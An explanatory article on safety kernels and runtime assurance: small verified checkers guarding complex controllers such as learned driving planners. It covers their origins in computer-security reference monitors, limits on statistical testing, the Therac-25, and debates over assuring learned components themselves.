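# Safety Kernels: Small Trusted Checkers for Complex Autonomous Systems

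## What a safety kernel is

A safety kernel is a small, isolated and heavily verified part of a control system. Every command that could cause harm must pass through it before reaching the machinery, so that certain limits hold whatever the rest of the system does. Engineers use safety kernels when the rest of the system is too large or opaque to verify, as with some aircraft autopilots, surgical devices and self-driving vehicles. The wider practice of guarding an unverified controller during operation with a checker and a simple backup is called runtime assurance.

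A self-driving car might use a learned planner, a neural network that turns camera and radar data into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. The planner drives well, but nobody can fully predict how it will behave on a street unlike those in its training data. A much smaller program between the planner and the wheels enforces one safety rule: the car must always be able to stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle in its lane.

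The planner is the complex component (some authors call it the "doer"), and the small program is the checker, or monitor. Braking to a standstill in the lane is the fallback, the simple, verified behaviour that takes over when the checker rejects a command. Isolation is whatever keeps a fault in the planner from reaching the checker, such as a separate processor or memory that the planner cannot write to. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) explains that isolation is needed because a task that performs an action incorrectly will probably monitor it incorrectly too. Commands can reach the actuators, the devices that turn a signal into force, only through the checker.

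The safety kernel consists of the checker, the fallback and the isolation. The trusted base includes the kernel and everything else that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, such as the radar that measures the gap ahead and the brakes.

Now suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane. The planner wrongly classifies the space as open road and commands more throttle. The checker uses the car's speed and the gap to the van to calculate where the car would be after one more control cycle at that throttle. If the brakes could still stop the car short of the van from that point, the checker passes the command to the motor unchanged. If they could not, the checker discards the command and the fallback applies the brakes. The calculation doesn't depend on how the planner chose the command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count this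 as a large part of the appeal, because verifying the checker gets no harder as the controller grows more complex and doesn't have to be repeated when the controller changes.

The checker has to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The checker must therefore keep the system inside the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

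### The reference monitor

The design comes from computer security. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted to process classified and unclassified work on the same machine at the same time, for users with different clearances or none. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that no commercial system was fit for this. "Tiger teams" that tried to break into such systems had succeeded every time. Anderson thought that even a failed attempt would have left the machine's security unknown.

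The panel recommended building on the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user behind it may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson attached three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamperproof, since a check that a hostile program can alter protects nothing.
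- It must always be invoked. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied the requirements for a reference monitor to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Successful break-ins had already shown that it was not tamper-proof.

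The same test applies to the car. A second wire from the planner to the throttle breaks the requirement that the check is always invoked. Shared memory that a planner fault can overwrite breaks the requirement of tamper resistance, even though there is no attacker. A checker that contains a large neural network breaks the requirement that the checker be small.

Anderson called the software that implements the monitor and its access controls a "security kernel". By 1980 several groups were building these kernels. That year, Walker's *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* restated the requirements as completeness, isolation and correctness. Correctness meant that the kernel performs its intended function "and no other function". Walker also repeated the warning that break-in tests cannot establish that a system deserves trust, even when they find no flaws.

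Security kernels rely on two conditions that do not hold for a car. First, Anderson's model assumed hardware that either works properly or tolerates its own faults, but in a machine that moves, a failed sensor or brake is one of the main concerns. Second, a security kernel can nearly always refuse a request safely, because a file that stays closed leaks nothing. A car keeps moving after its planner's commands are refused, so a safety kernel needs a fallback as well as a way to block commands.

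### From security to safety

Researchers in software safety took up the idea in the 1980s. Nancy Leveson and three colleagues presented *Design for Safe Software* in 1983, which later work cites as an early source. At a symposium in Glasgow in 1986, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, asked whether a kernel could guarantee properties other than security. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) answered with a qualified yes. A kernel can rigorously guarantee that "certain faults of commission will not occur", and he set out the formal statement that such a guarantee supports.

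A fault of commission is a harmful action, such as accelerating into the van. A fault of omission is a failure to do something that safety required, as when the planner freezes and never sends a brake command. A gate on the command path can prevent faults of commission by blocking bad commands, but it can't prevent faults of omission, because no command arrives for it to block.

In the early 1990s, John Knight and Kevin Wika at the University of Virginia tried the idea on two real applications. One was the Magnetic Stereotaxis System, an experimental neurosurgical device that steers a small magnet through the brain with six superconducting electromagnets. The other was the university's 2-megawatt research reactor. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, they identified 42 safety rules for the surgical device and a preliminary 43 for the reactor. Many of the rules are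 simple. For example, the coil currents must go to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second, and the total X-ray dose in an operation must stay below 100 millirem.

Knight and Wika made a distinction that still separates real safety kernels from other systems given that name. Some earlier "safety kernels" provided services that kept the system safe if the application used them properly. Rushby's kind controls access to all the devices, so it enforces its rules regardless of what the application does. In the car, the first kind would be a braking routine that the planner may call, and the second would be a checker that the planner cannot bypass.

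Their reactor rules also require more than a gate on commands. One rule forbids withdrawing control rods faster than 1.5 millimetres per second. Another requires adjusting the regulating rod at least once a second, so doing nothing violates it. Others require an emergency shutdown under certain conditions, such as when coolant flow falls below 3,400 litres a minute. To enforce rules like these, a checker has to watch the state of the plant and act even when there is no command to check.

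Knight and Wika sorted all the rules into twelve categories and found that the two sets had similar forms and differed mostly in application-specific detail. This suggested that engineers could reuse a kernel and tailor it by filling in parameters. The prototype was to cover only the six categories closest to the devices, because adding the rest would have brought less benefit and made the kernel harder to assure. Two systems are limited evidence of generality, and Knight and Wika claimed only "a strong possibility".

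Wika and Knight (1994) concluded from the surgical project, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, that a safety kernel would generally have to coexist with a large amount of software that is unreliable or of unknown quality, and they designed for that. A dissertation based on the same two case studies, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, reported that a kernel could feasibly enforce a significant set of device-level rules despite certain component failures. These results came from research prototypes, so they are evidence about feasibility but not about how such kernels perform over years of service.

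### What a safety kernel is not

A safety kernel is most likely to be confused with an operating system kernel, which allocates memory, processor time and devices among running programs. In security, the two kinds of kernel overlapped. Walker described the security kernel as a small, primitive operating system. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that such kernels tended to become large, complex and unstructured, and proposed a bottom layer that only keeps programs apart.

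A safety kernel, by contrast, holds rules about a particular machine. *A safety critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025) explains that safety functions belong to a specific combination of software and hardware, while the recent certificate it discusses treats Linux as an element "out of context", without reference to a particular system. A certified Linux might be a sounder base for running a checker, but it contains no rule such as one requiring a vehicle to stop short of a van. Even Knight and Wika's reusable kernel needs the numbers for its machine before it can enforce anything.

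A watchdog timer is a simpler device that resets a processor when its program stalls. A planner that keeps running on schedule will never trigger it, even while commanding full throttle towards the van. Rushby (1994), in *Critical System Properties*, gives an example, taken from Leveson, of a stall that remains dangerous even after the watchdog ends it. A reactor protection program first marks every plant variable as normal, then checks each against its limit, and stalls halfway through. The watchdog breaks the stall, but the variables that the program never reached are still marked as normal, so the reactor may keep running when it should shut down. The fix is to change the program so that it marks every variable as out of limits at the start and clears each one only after checking it.

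Duplicating the software doesn't solve the problem either. Designers often run the same computation on several computers and use the majority result. As Rushby explains, this masks a fault only if the copies fail more or less independently, which is a reasonable assumption for physical faults in hardware but much more doubtful for design mistakes. The Space Shuttle ran identical primary flight software on four computers. That protected the crew if one computer failed, but a single software bug could have affected all four at once. Three copies of the planner would likewise all mistake the van for open road.

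Testing before release samples the planner's behaviour, and Knight and Wika point out that demonstrating the dependability of safety-critical software would take an infeasible number of tests. A checker instead evaluates the command the planner has issued in the situation that has arisen. The checker still needs testing, but there is far less of it to test.

### Responses, errors and integrity levels

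Hobbs and colleagues describe the runtime assurance mechanism as a function that takes the system's current state and the controller's command, and returns the command that the actuators receive. The returned command has to keep the system safe and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the controller's command. A command that is already safe passes through unchanged. A checker can respond to an unsafe command in three ways.

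The kernel can block the command. One of the neurosurgery rules requires an X-ray source to have been off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on again. If the kernel discards a premature "on" command, the source stays off, which is safe. Blocking alone is enough only where doing nothing is safe, so it is not enough for the car or the van.

The checker can change an unsafe command to the nearest safe one. If the planner commands hard acceleration when only gentle acceleration would leave room to stop, the checker tells the motor to accelerate gently. This keeps the ride smooth and leaves the planner with most of its control, but the checker has to calculate safe commands as well as recognise unsafe ones.

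The kernel can instead switch to the fallback, as in the design known as Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the complex component was a person. A student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

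A checker can make mistakes too. In a missed hazard, it fails to act when it should, perhaps because the radar didn't detect a van. In a false intervention, it acts when nothing is wrong, such as by braking hard for a steel plate in the road, which can be dangerous if another car is close behind.

Safety standards assign each component an integrity level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop it given the harm it could cause. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 has grades from A to D, with D the strictest. (In computer security, an integrity level instead rates how far data or a program can be trusted.) Much of the commercial interest in safety kernels comes from these safety grades. If the checker and the fallback can meet the strictest grade, the planner might need only a lower one. This matters because no one knows how to develop a large neural network to the strictest grade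 by traditional methods.

Engineers disagree about whether a safety kernel reduces the need to assure the planner itself. Some think the safety case should rest on the small checker, because it is the only part anyone can verify thoroughly, and that the planner can then be as complex as its makers like. Others think the planner needs its own assurance, because a checker enforces only the rules someone managed to write down and depends on what the sensors report. Hobbs and colleagues favour runtime assurance but partly accept the second view, since they want it to add to confidence in the controller rather than replace it.

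## The case for relying on a small checker

The argument for relying on the checker starts from how little anyone can know about the planner. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two approaches to systems with learned components. Engineers who take the "trustworthy" perspective try to assure the learned component itself, while those who take the "dependability" perspective, as Bloomfield and Rushby mostly do, won't rely on a critical component unless they understand its behaviour almost completely. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so these engineers trust it as little as they can and surround it with simpler guards. One example is a geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area. It needs the vehicle's position and the boundary, but no information about how the vehicle's software chooses a route.

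Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works. Engineers don't know this about learned components, so they should treat these components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while they run. Bloomfield and Rushby write that trying to make the learned component itself trustworthy is "intrinsically difficult and typically provides little credible assurance". They concede that a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other traffic, which is hard to do without machine learning, so some guards will themselves contain learned parts.

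### How long a test would take

One reply is that enough driving without a dangerous failure could justify trusting a planner. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, works out how much driving would be enough.

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out and any fault is there from the first day. This is because the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order, and only some of them trigger the fault. Suppose each input triggers it with the same small probability *p*, and the program handles *K* inputs an hour. The chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very nearly e^(−*rt*), where *r* = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour.

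Suppose the planner has run for *t* hours without failing, and its makers want 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below *r* per hour. If the rate were *r* or higher, the probability of a failure-free run that long would be at most e^(−*rt*). For that probability to be no more than 0.05, *t* must be at least ln 20 / *r*, or about 3/*r* hours.

| Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 10,000 machines |
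|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

The last row is the relevant one for aircraft and similar systems. Butler and Finelli put the traditional requirement for life-critical systems at between one failure in ten million and one in a billion, for a mission of one to ten hours. Their example uses the strict end of that range, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years to produce one. These systems cost so much that a test can rarely use more than ten copies, they add. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, Bloomfield and Rushby give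 a shorter test time of a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. By the formula above, a billion failure-free hours would give only about 63% confidence that the system meets that rate.

Testing on a large fleet of cars does not solve this problem. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take a little over eight years to accumulate three billion hours, and members of the public would be riding in them during the test. The hours also count only if the software stays the same throughout. Each new version of the planner restarts the count unless someone can argue that the change was harmless, which requires an understanding of the planner that nobody has.

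Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough either. Statisticians have models that estimate a repaired program's reliability by extrapolating from the faults already removed. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which removing a program's first six bugs cut its failure probability from 0.98 per input to 0.0008. To reach the target at ten inputs a second, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, even if the model stayed accurate that far beyond the data.

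Another possibility is to have separate teams write several versions of the planner and have the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. Even an experiment that found no coincident failures would prove little, because if versions failed together once in ten million hours, a test could run for a century and would probably never observe it.

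Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". This limit also applies to the checker, since testing can't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours for a 500-line program or for a neural network. The advantage of the small program is that engineers can have good grounds for confidence in it before testing begins, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that prior confidence reduces the amount of testing needed.

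A simplified calculation illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a program either never fails or fails once in a billion hours, and the engineers want to be 95% sure that it never fails. If they start at even odds, they need 2.9 billion failure-free hours, almost the same as before. If a proof or a thorough analysis has already made them 90% sure, they need about 750 million. If it has made them 95% sure, they need none. Any feasible amount of testing adds little at this level of reliability, so nearly all the confidence has to come from understanding the program.

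This doesn't show that proof delivers such reliability in practice. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that no experiment can compare formal verification with other methods at these failure rates, because it would take thousands of years. People who prefer a proved checker to a heavily tested planner rely on reasoning about what a proof covers.

### A proof that leaves out the planner

The case for a kernel therefore depends on whether engineers can prove something useful about a small part of a system while knowing nothing about the rest. Rushby gave the formal statement of what they would have to prove, and Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets it out in symbols:

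∀α ∈ op\* : P(α)

Here P is the safety rule, written as a condition that is either true or false. An "op" is any operation inside or outside the kernel, and op\* is the set of all sequences of operations, of any length. The formula means that P holds after every sequence α. These sequences include everything the planner could do, whether it works, has a bug or someone has replaced it with another program.

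Ammann gives two conditions that must hold before a kernel can guarantee this. P must refer only to variables the kernel controls, and behaviour outside the kernel must not be able to make P false.

The neurosurgery rule about the X-ray source, which must have been off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on again, shows how the proof works. Let the kernel store whether the source is on and when it last went off. P is then the condition that, every time the kernel switched the source on, at least 0.2 seconds had passed since it last went off. The proof goes one operation at a time:

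- When the machine has just started, the kernel hasn't switched the source on, so P holds.
- If P holds and the kernel performs "off", nothing has come on, so P still holds.
- If P holds and the application requests "on", the kernel compares the clock with the stored time and refuses if the gap is too short, so P still holds.
- If P holds and anything happens outside the kernel, P still holds, because outside software can't change the stored values or reach the source.

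Every sequence consists of steps like these, so P holds after every sequence. This last step of the proof covers the whole application, and it would be just as short if the application had ten million lines. This is what people mean when they say that a kernel concentrates the proof effort. Kernels are kept small because the work of the proof grows with the number and complexity of the kernel's operations.

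The proof makes no assumption about how likely the application is to misbehave, so it doesn't need the planner's failure rate, which nobody can measure. Ammann notes that designers of security kernels assume an adversary wrote the rest of the software to get around the kernel. Safety engineers seldom face such an adversary, but the assumption is still useful because it also covers every accident.

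The proof does depend on the kernel's variables matching the world. If a stuck relay leaves the X-ray source on after the kernel has recorded it as off, P still holds for the variables, but the patient is still receiving X-rays. The relay and the clock belong to the trusted base, and engineers have to assure them separately. Ammann's first condition is harder to meet for a car than for an X-ray source, because a kernel controls the throttle but not the position of the van ahead.

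The formula also shows why Rushby claimed only that a kernel can prevent certain faults of commission. P has to hold after every sequence, including the empty sequence and those in which the planner stops doing anything. "The kernel has never passed a throttle command that broke the stopping rule" is true in all these cases, but "The car has braked" is false after the empty sequence, so it can't serve as P.

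A rule with a deadline has the same difficulty. Ammann's example is a reactor whose software must always issue a shutdown command within a set time after a sensor passes its limit. If the application is responsible for issuing that command, there is some sequence of events in which it never does. The kernel can guarantee the rule only by issuing the command itself, as it would for Knight and Wika's reactor rules. Its builders then have to prove both that it acts in time and that it never acts wrongly. This makes the kernel larger and the proof harder, although the proof still doesn't have to cover the planner.

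### Replacing the planner

If the proof doesn't mention the planner, developers should be able to replace the planner without repeating the safety case. This is very useful for learned components, which developers retrain often. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, observe that new versions arrive too fast to recertify the whole control loop each time. ("Generator" is their word for the complex component, since it generates proposals.) They asked exactly when the safety guarantee is independent of the planner, and found that the guarantee depends on the planner for one widely used kind of checker.

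That checker examines each proposed action separately and has some chance of error. It might run a few random simulations of the action, or use a second neural network to score it. Suppose it wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time, and at some moment every action the planner can generate is unsafe. If the planner proposes one action and uses the fallback when the checker rejects it, an unsafe action gets through with probability 0.05. If the planner instead keeps proposing actions until one passes, the checker has to be right every time. The probability that it makes a mistake within *k* tries is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50.

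These figures assume that the checker's errors on different actions are independent. In the worst case, the checker is never wrong about two actions at once, so the error probabilities add up to 0.50 after 10 tries and 1 after 20. If the checker is instead wrong about either all the actions or none of them, retrying makes no difference and the figure stays at 0.05.

This can happen even if the planner isn't hostile. Many planners generate a batch of candidates and take the best one that passes. Suppose version 1 of a planner sends the checker one candidate in each cycle and version 2 sends fifty. The checker is unchanged, and its error rate on any single action is still 5%, but in the bad situation above the risk has risen about eighteenfold. The makers would be wrong to reuse the old safety case for the new planner.

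Wan and colleagues' remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. Before it considers any proposal, the checker calculates the set of actions it will allow in the current state. The engineers then limit the probability that this set contains even one unsafe action. The planner can retry as often as it likes without picking an unsafe action unless the set contains one, in which case the worst possible planner will find it. The greatest risk that any planner can create is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that this kind of certification is necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe proposals that holds for every planner.

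The result also needs a no-bypass rule. Most of this rule restates Anderson's requirement that the check is always invoked. The machine carries out only proposals in the certified set, and otherwise engages the fallback. Wan and colleagues add that the planner must not be able to influence the set by supplying information. A checker that used the planner's estimate of the gap to the van would break the rule, even if every command passed through it.

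The car's stopping rule fits this scheme well. From the speed and the gap, the checker can calculate the highest throttle setting that still leaves room to stop, and the set contains every setting up to that ceiling. The ceiling stays the same however many settings the planner proposes, so retrying does not help. The calculation is deterministic, so the only statistical error in the set comes from measuring the speed and the gap. Wan and colleagues recommend this design in general.

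Their bound for a whole journey says that the probability of breaking the safety rule is at most the sum of the risks at each decision, plus the chance that something in the underlying design, such as the fallback, doesn't perform as certified. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If engineers divide a one-in-a-thousand hourly risk of a violation equally among these decisions, each can have a risk of only about one in 36 million. A checker that is wrong 5% of the time is far too unreliable to meet this limit, whatever the planner does.

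This mathematical result comes from a draft preprint and depends on assumptions about the fallback and the actuators. A companion theorem limits how safe and useful any such checker can be at the same time when its sensors leave the state uncertain. Within those limits, the claim that makers can swap planners freely holds in a narrower form, for checkers that certify sets and control every route to the machinery. With such a checker, a poor planner will trigger the fallback more often and get less done, but the bound on violations stays the same.

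### The Therac-25

The example people cite most often in favour of independent checks is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that no longer had them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, which killed or seriously injured patients (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

According to Leveson and Turner, the computer in the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. The manufacturers kept the standard hardware interlocks, which physically prevent an operation unless some condition holds. The Online Ethics Center says the Therac-20 protected against overdose with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, while the Therac-25 relied more heavily on software.

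A small checker could have enforced the rule that the Therac-25 violated. The machine used very different beam intensities for different treatments, and a turntable moved the matching equipment into the path of the beam. Ammann cites the mismatch between beam intensity and turntable position as a serious violation of a simple, well-understood rule. The rule forbids a fault of commission, which is firing the beam when the two don't match. The fallback is also easy, because keeping the beam off prevents an overdose.

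The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison. After the accidents, physicists found a similar software error in it. Leveson and Turner report that the error was only a nuisance that could blow fuses, because the Therac-20 still had independent circuits to stop the beam.

According to the Online Ethics Center, engineers at the manufacturer, AECL, couldn't reproduce the reported accidents, so they at first assumed a hardware fault and made minor fixes. The company then announced that safety had improved by several orders of magnitude. It could not practically have confirmed this by testing. To show that a failure rate had fallen from one in 1,000 hours to one in a million, it would have needed three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years on one machine.

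A later safety review of the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection found no path through it that would cause a malfunction. But *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* records that the reviewers still couldn't reach a high level of confidence, because the code was complex, it used a great many variables and their time was limited. AECL therefore began to retrofit interlocks that didn't depend on the computer. One change it announced in February 1987 was a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse. The circuit works without any analysis of the code that sets the beam, and Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

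Better software engineering might also have removed the errors that hurt people, since AECL had neglected ordinary practice. But the Therac-20 suggests that the interlocks would have prevented overdoses even with such an error in place. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces standard hardware backups and interlocks in safety-critical systems, and often controls the backups that remain.

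The Therac-25 may also be an unusually favourable example for the checker, because its accidents involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner caution that this is rare among computer-related accidents. Most come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a condition nobody thought to include. An independent checker catches code that breaks a known rule, but if its designers work from the same incomplete requirements, it will let through the same dangerous command.

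## The case for assuring the complex component itself

The Therac-25 broke an unusually simple rule. Engineers who want evidence about the planner itself argue that the worst hazards in traffic can't be reduced to a rule that simple. They add that accidents often happen while every part of a system, including the checker, works as specified. Most of them would keep the checker, but they also want separate evidence about the planner's training data, errors and record on the road, because the planner will make some mistakes that no checker recognises.

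### Hazards that no short rule describes

The car's stopping rule is short because braking follows a regular pattern. For any gap, the car will crash above a critical speed and is safe at every lower speed, so engineers don't have to examine the lower speeds one by one. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) contrasts this regularity with software decisions, where no physical law makes similar inputs produce similar results. For example, no quantity in a camera image rises steadily from "open road" to "delivery van".

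Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that rules about collisions refer to objects and their movements, but a camera delivers pixels. The pixels have to be turned into objects before a checker can apply its rule. If the checker uses the planner's list of objects, it will miss a van that the planner missed. If it builds its own list from camera images, it needs the kind of learned part that Bloomfield and Rushby concede some guards will contain, and engineers can't verify that part any better than they can verify the planner.

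Prediction is harder still. Suppose a pedestrian standing one metre from the lane could step towards it at 1.5 metres a second, reaching it in two-thirds of a second. Suppose also that the checker takes half a second to react and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. At *v* metres a second, the car needs *v*/2 + *v*²/14 metres to stop. If she steps out when the car is farther away than that, it can stop in time. If she steps out when it is within 2*v*/3 metres, it will pass her before she reaches the lane. To avoid hitting her without predicting what she will do, the car must travel slowly enough that one of these is true at every distance, so *v*/2 + *v*²/14 can't exceed 2*v*/3. This limits the car to 2.3 metres a second, or about 8 kilometres an hour, past everyone who stands that close to the road. Human drivers go faster because they judge whether someone is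 about to step out, and nobody has a short formula for that judgement.

People who favour checkers reply that a safety rule can misjudge some cases as long as it errs on the safe side, and that radar can detect a solid object without identifying it as a van. This works for the van, but erring on the safe side with the pedestrian would mean crawling past every bus stop, which would make the car of little use. Zheng and colleagues, who favour guarding learned components, would have the perception network report explicit objects with a measure of uncertainty, and report "unknown" when it can't give a reliable answer. A small checker could then apply rules to those objects. They concede that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions will still cause errors in the reported objects.

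To build a checker that allows for such errors, engineers need to know how large the errors can be, which means studying the perception network. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues accept that networks will misjudge distances and processors will miss deadlines, and they calculate how far the combined errors can push a system from its ideal path. Their method works with an imperfect planner but requires measurements of the learned component, which therefore can't remain a complete black box.

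### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson makes a different argument in her broader work on accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she retells an accident at a chemical reactor whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and had not yet fully increased the cooling when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left its controls as they were, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

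The program met its requirements. Holding the controls steady was itself a kind of fallback, which somebody had judged safe without considering the time between adding the catalyst and increasing the cooling. A checker built from the same requirements would have enforced that fallback.

Leveson concludes that safety belongs to the system as a whole and that engineers can't establish it by making each part reliable. In her theory, accidents happen when the people and machines that control a process fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits, often because their picture of the process is wrong. Her method of analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The engineers then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every command they ask whether it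 would be dangerous:

- to leave it out when it is needed
- to give it at all
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise. For the car, this analysis might reveal that the planner sometimes pulls into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van. If a cyclist then appears ahead, the checker stops the car in its current lane, as specified, and leaves it facing oncoming traffic.

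Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, agrees that safety failures generally come from unanticipated interactions, and gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies whole aeroplanes and engines but not their components. In one of his examples, two identical processors compute the same function of an input, and a checker passes on the result only if they agree. Rushby used an automated search to find cases in which this arrangement would deliver a wrong answer. In one case, the processors and checker all work correctly, but the connection that copies the input to the processors, which could be as simple as a solder joint, is faulty and sends each a different wrong value. If the function happens to give the same result for both values, the checker passes on a wrong answer. Designers can remove this case by having each processor also forward its input to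 the checker, but that doesn't help if the faulty connection sends both processors the same wrong value.

Rushby, who proposed kernels for safety in the 1980s, concedes in the same paper that kernels and monitors "merely reduce the frequency or severity of failures". He still values them because a system with several layers of backup often copes well when a part shuts down cleanly but badly when it misbehaves.

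Leveson's argument gives the planner's defenders only limited support. A planner that has passed every assessment is still a component that met its specification, and it can take part in the same kinds of interaction. A checker that watches the state of the whole vehicle can catch some of these interactions, whatever caused them. Her method also produces a list of limits the system must stay within, some of which could become rules in a safety kernel. The argument best supports analysing the whole system before anyone writes the checker's rules.

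### How learning assurance works

The main proposal for assuring the planner itself is learning assurance, a set of procedures for finding and correcting errors in how a component learns from data. Aviation regulators need a new approach because their usual methods don't fit. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the example of coverage, a measure of how much of a program its tests have exercised. Every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

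The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, set out the procedure in a concept paper of 2024. A network that finds the runway in a camera image would go through roughly these steps:

1. The developers define the conditions in which the network has to work, such as a range of altitudes, light and weather. EASA calls this the operational design domain. They also set requirements for the network's performance and for the quality of its data.
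2. They collect and label images from across those conditions, then check for gaps. One method divides the conditions into boxes, such as low altitude at dusk in rain, and counts the images in each. Statistical tests compare the mix of images with the mix expected in service.
3. They divide the images into separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test. Training takes place offline, and they record how they produced each version of the network.
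4. They estimate how much worse the network will perform on new images than on those it learned from. This difference is the generalisation gap.
5. They transfer the finished network to the aircraft's computer and show that the transfer hasn't degraded its behaviour.
6. They convert its error rates into probabilities for the safety assessment of the whole system, and keep monitoring its performance in service.

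The second step depends heavily on judgement. Five altitude bands, four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and ten approach angles already make 1,000 boxes, and every further condition multiplies the number. Filling every box still doesn't show that a set of images is complete because, as EASA acknowledges, nobody can list all the backgrounds that might appear behind a runway.

In the fourth step, the error on new data equals the error on familiar data plus the generalisation gap, so an upper limit on the gap gives an upper limit on errors in service. EASA asks developers to add a safety margin based on that limit. If the margin is too large to be practical, they have to constrain the training further or change the design of the surrounding system.

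Suppose, as a simplified case, that a network makes no mistakes on a million independent test images. By the same reasoning that gives the limits on testing time, its developers can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than about three images in a million. At ten images a second, a camera produces 36,000 an hour, so the network could still make an error about every nine hours. Most single errors would be harmless because the next image would correct them, but successive images look alike, so a network that misreads one may well misread the next fifty.

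These figures are also averages, as EASA points out. A network could have an excellent average and still fail on every image of a rare condition, such as fresh snow on the runway. EASA therefore suggests looking for the conditions in which errors cluster, and restricting the network's use or adding other protection in those conditions. This helps with rare conditions that the developers have thought to photograph.

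### The standards in late 2026

European aviation has guidance and draft rules for learning assurance, but the industry standard is unfinished. EASA published a first set of draft specifications in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments invited until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present. A second proposal, to carry the draft specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation, was due during 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

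EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing a joint standard for developing aircraft components that use machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

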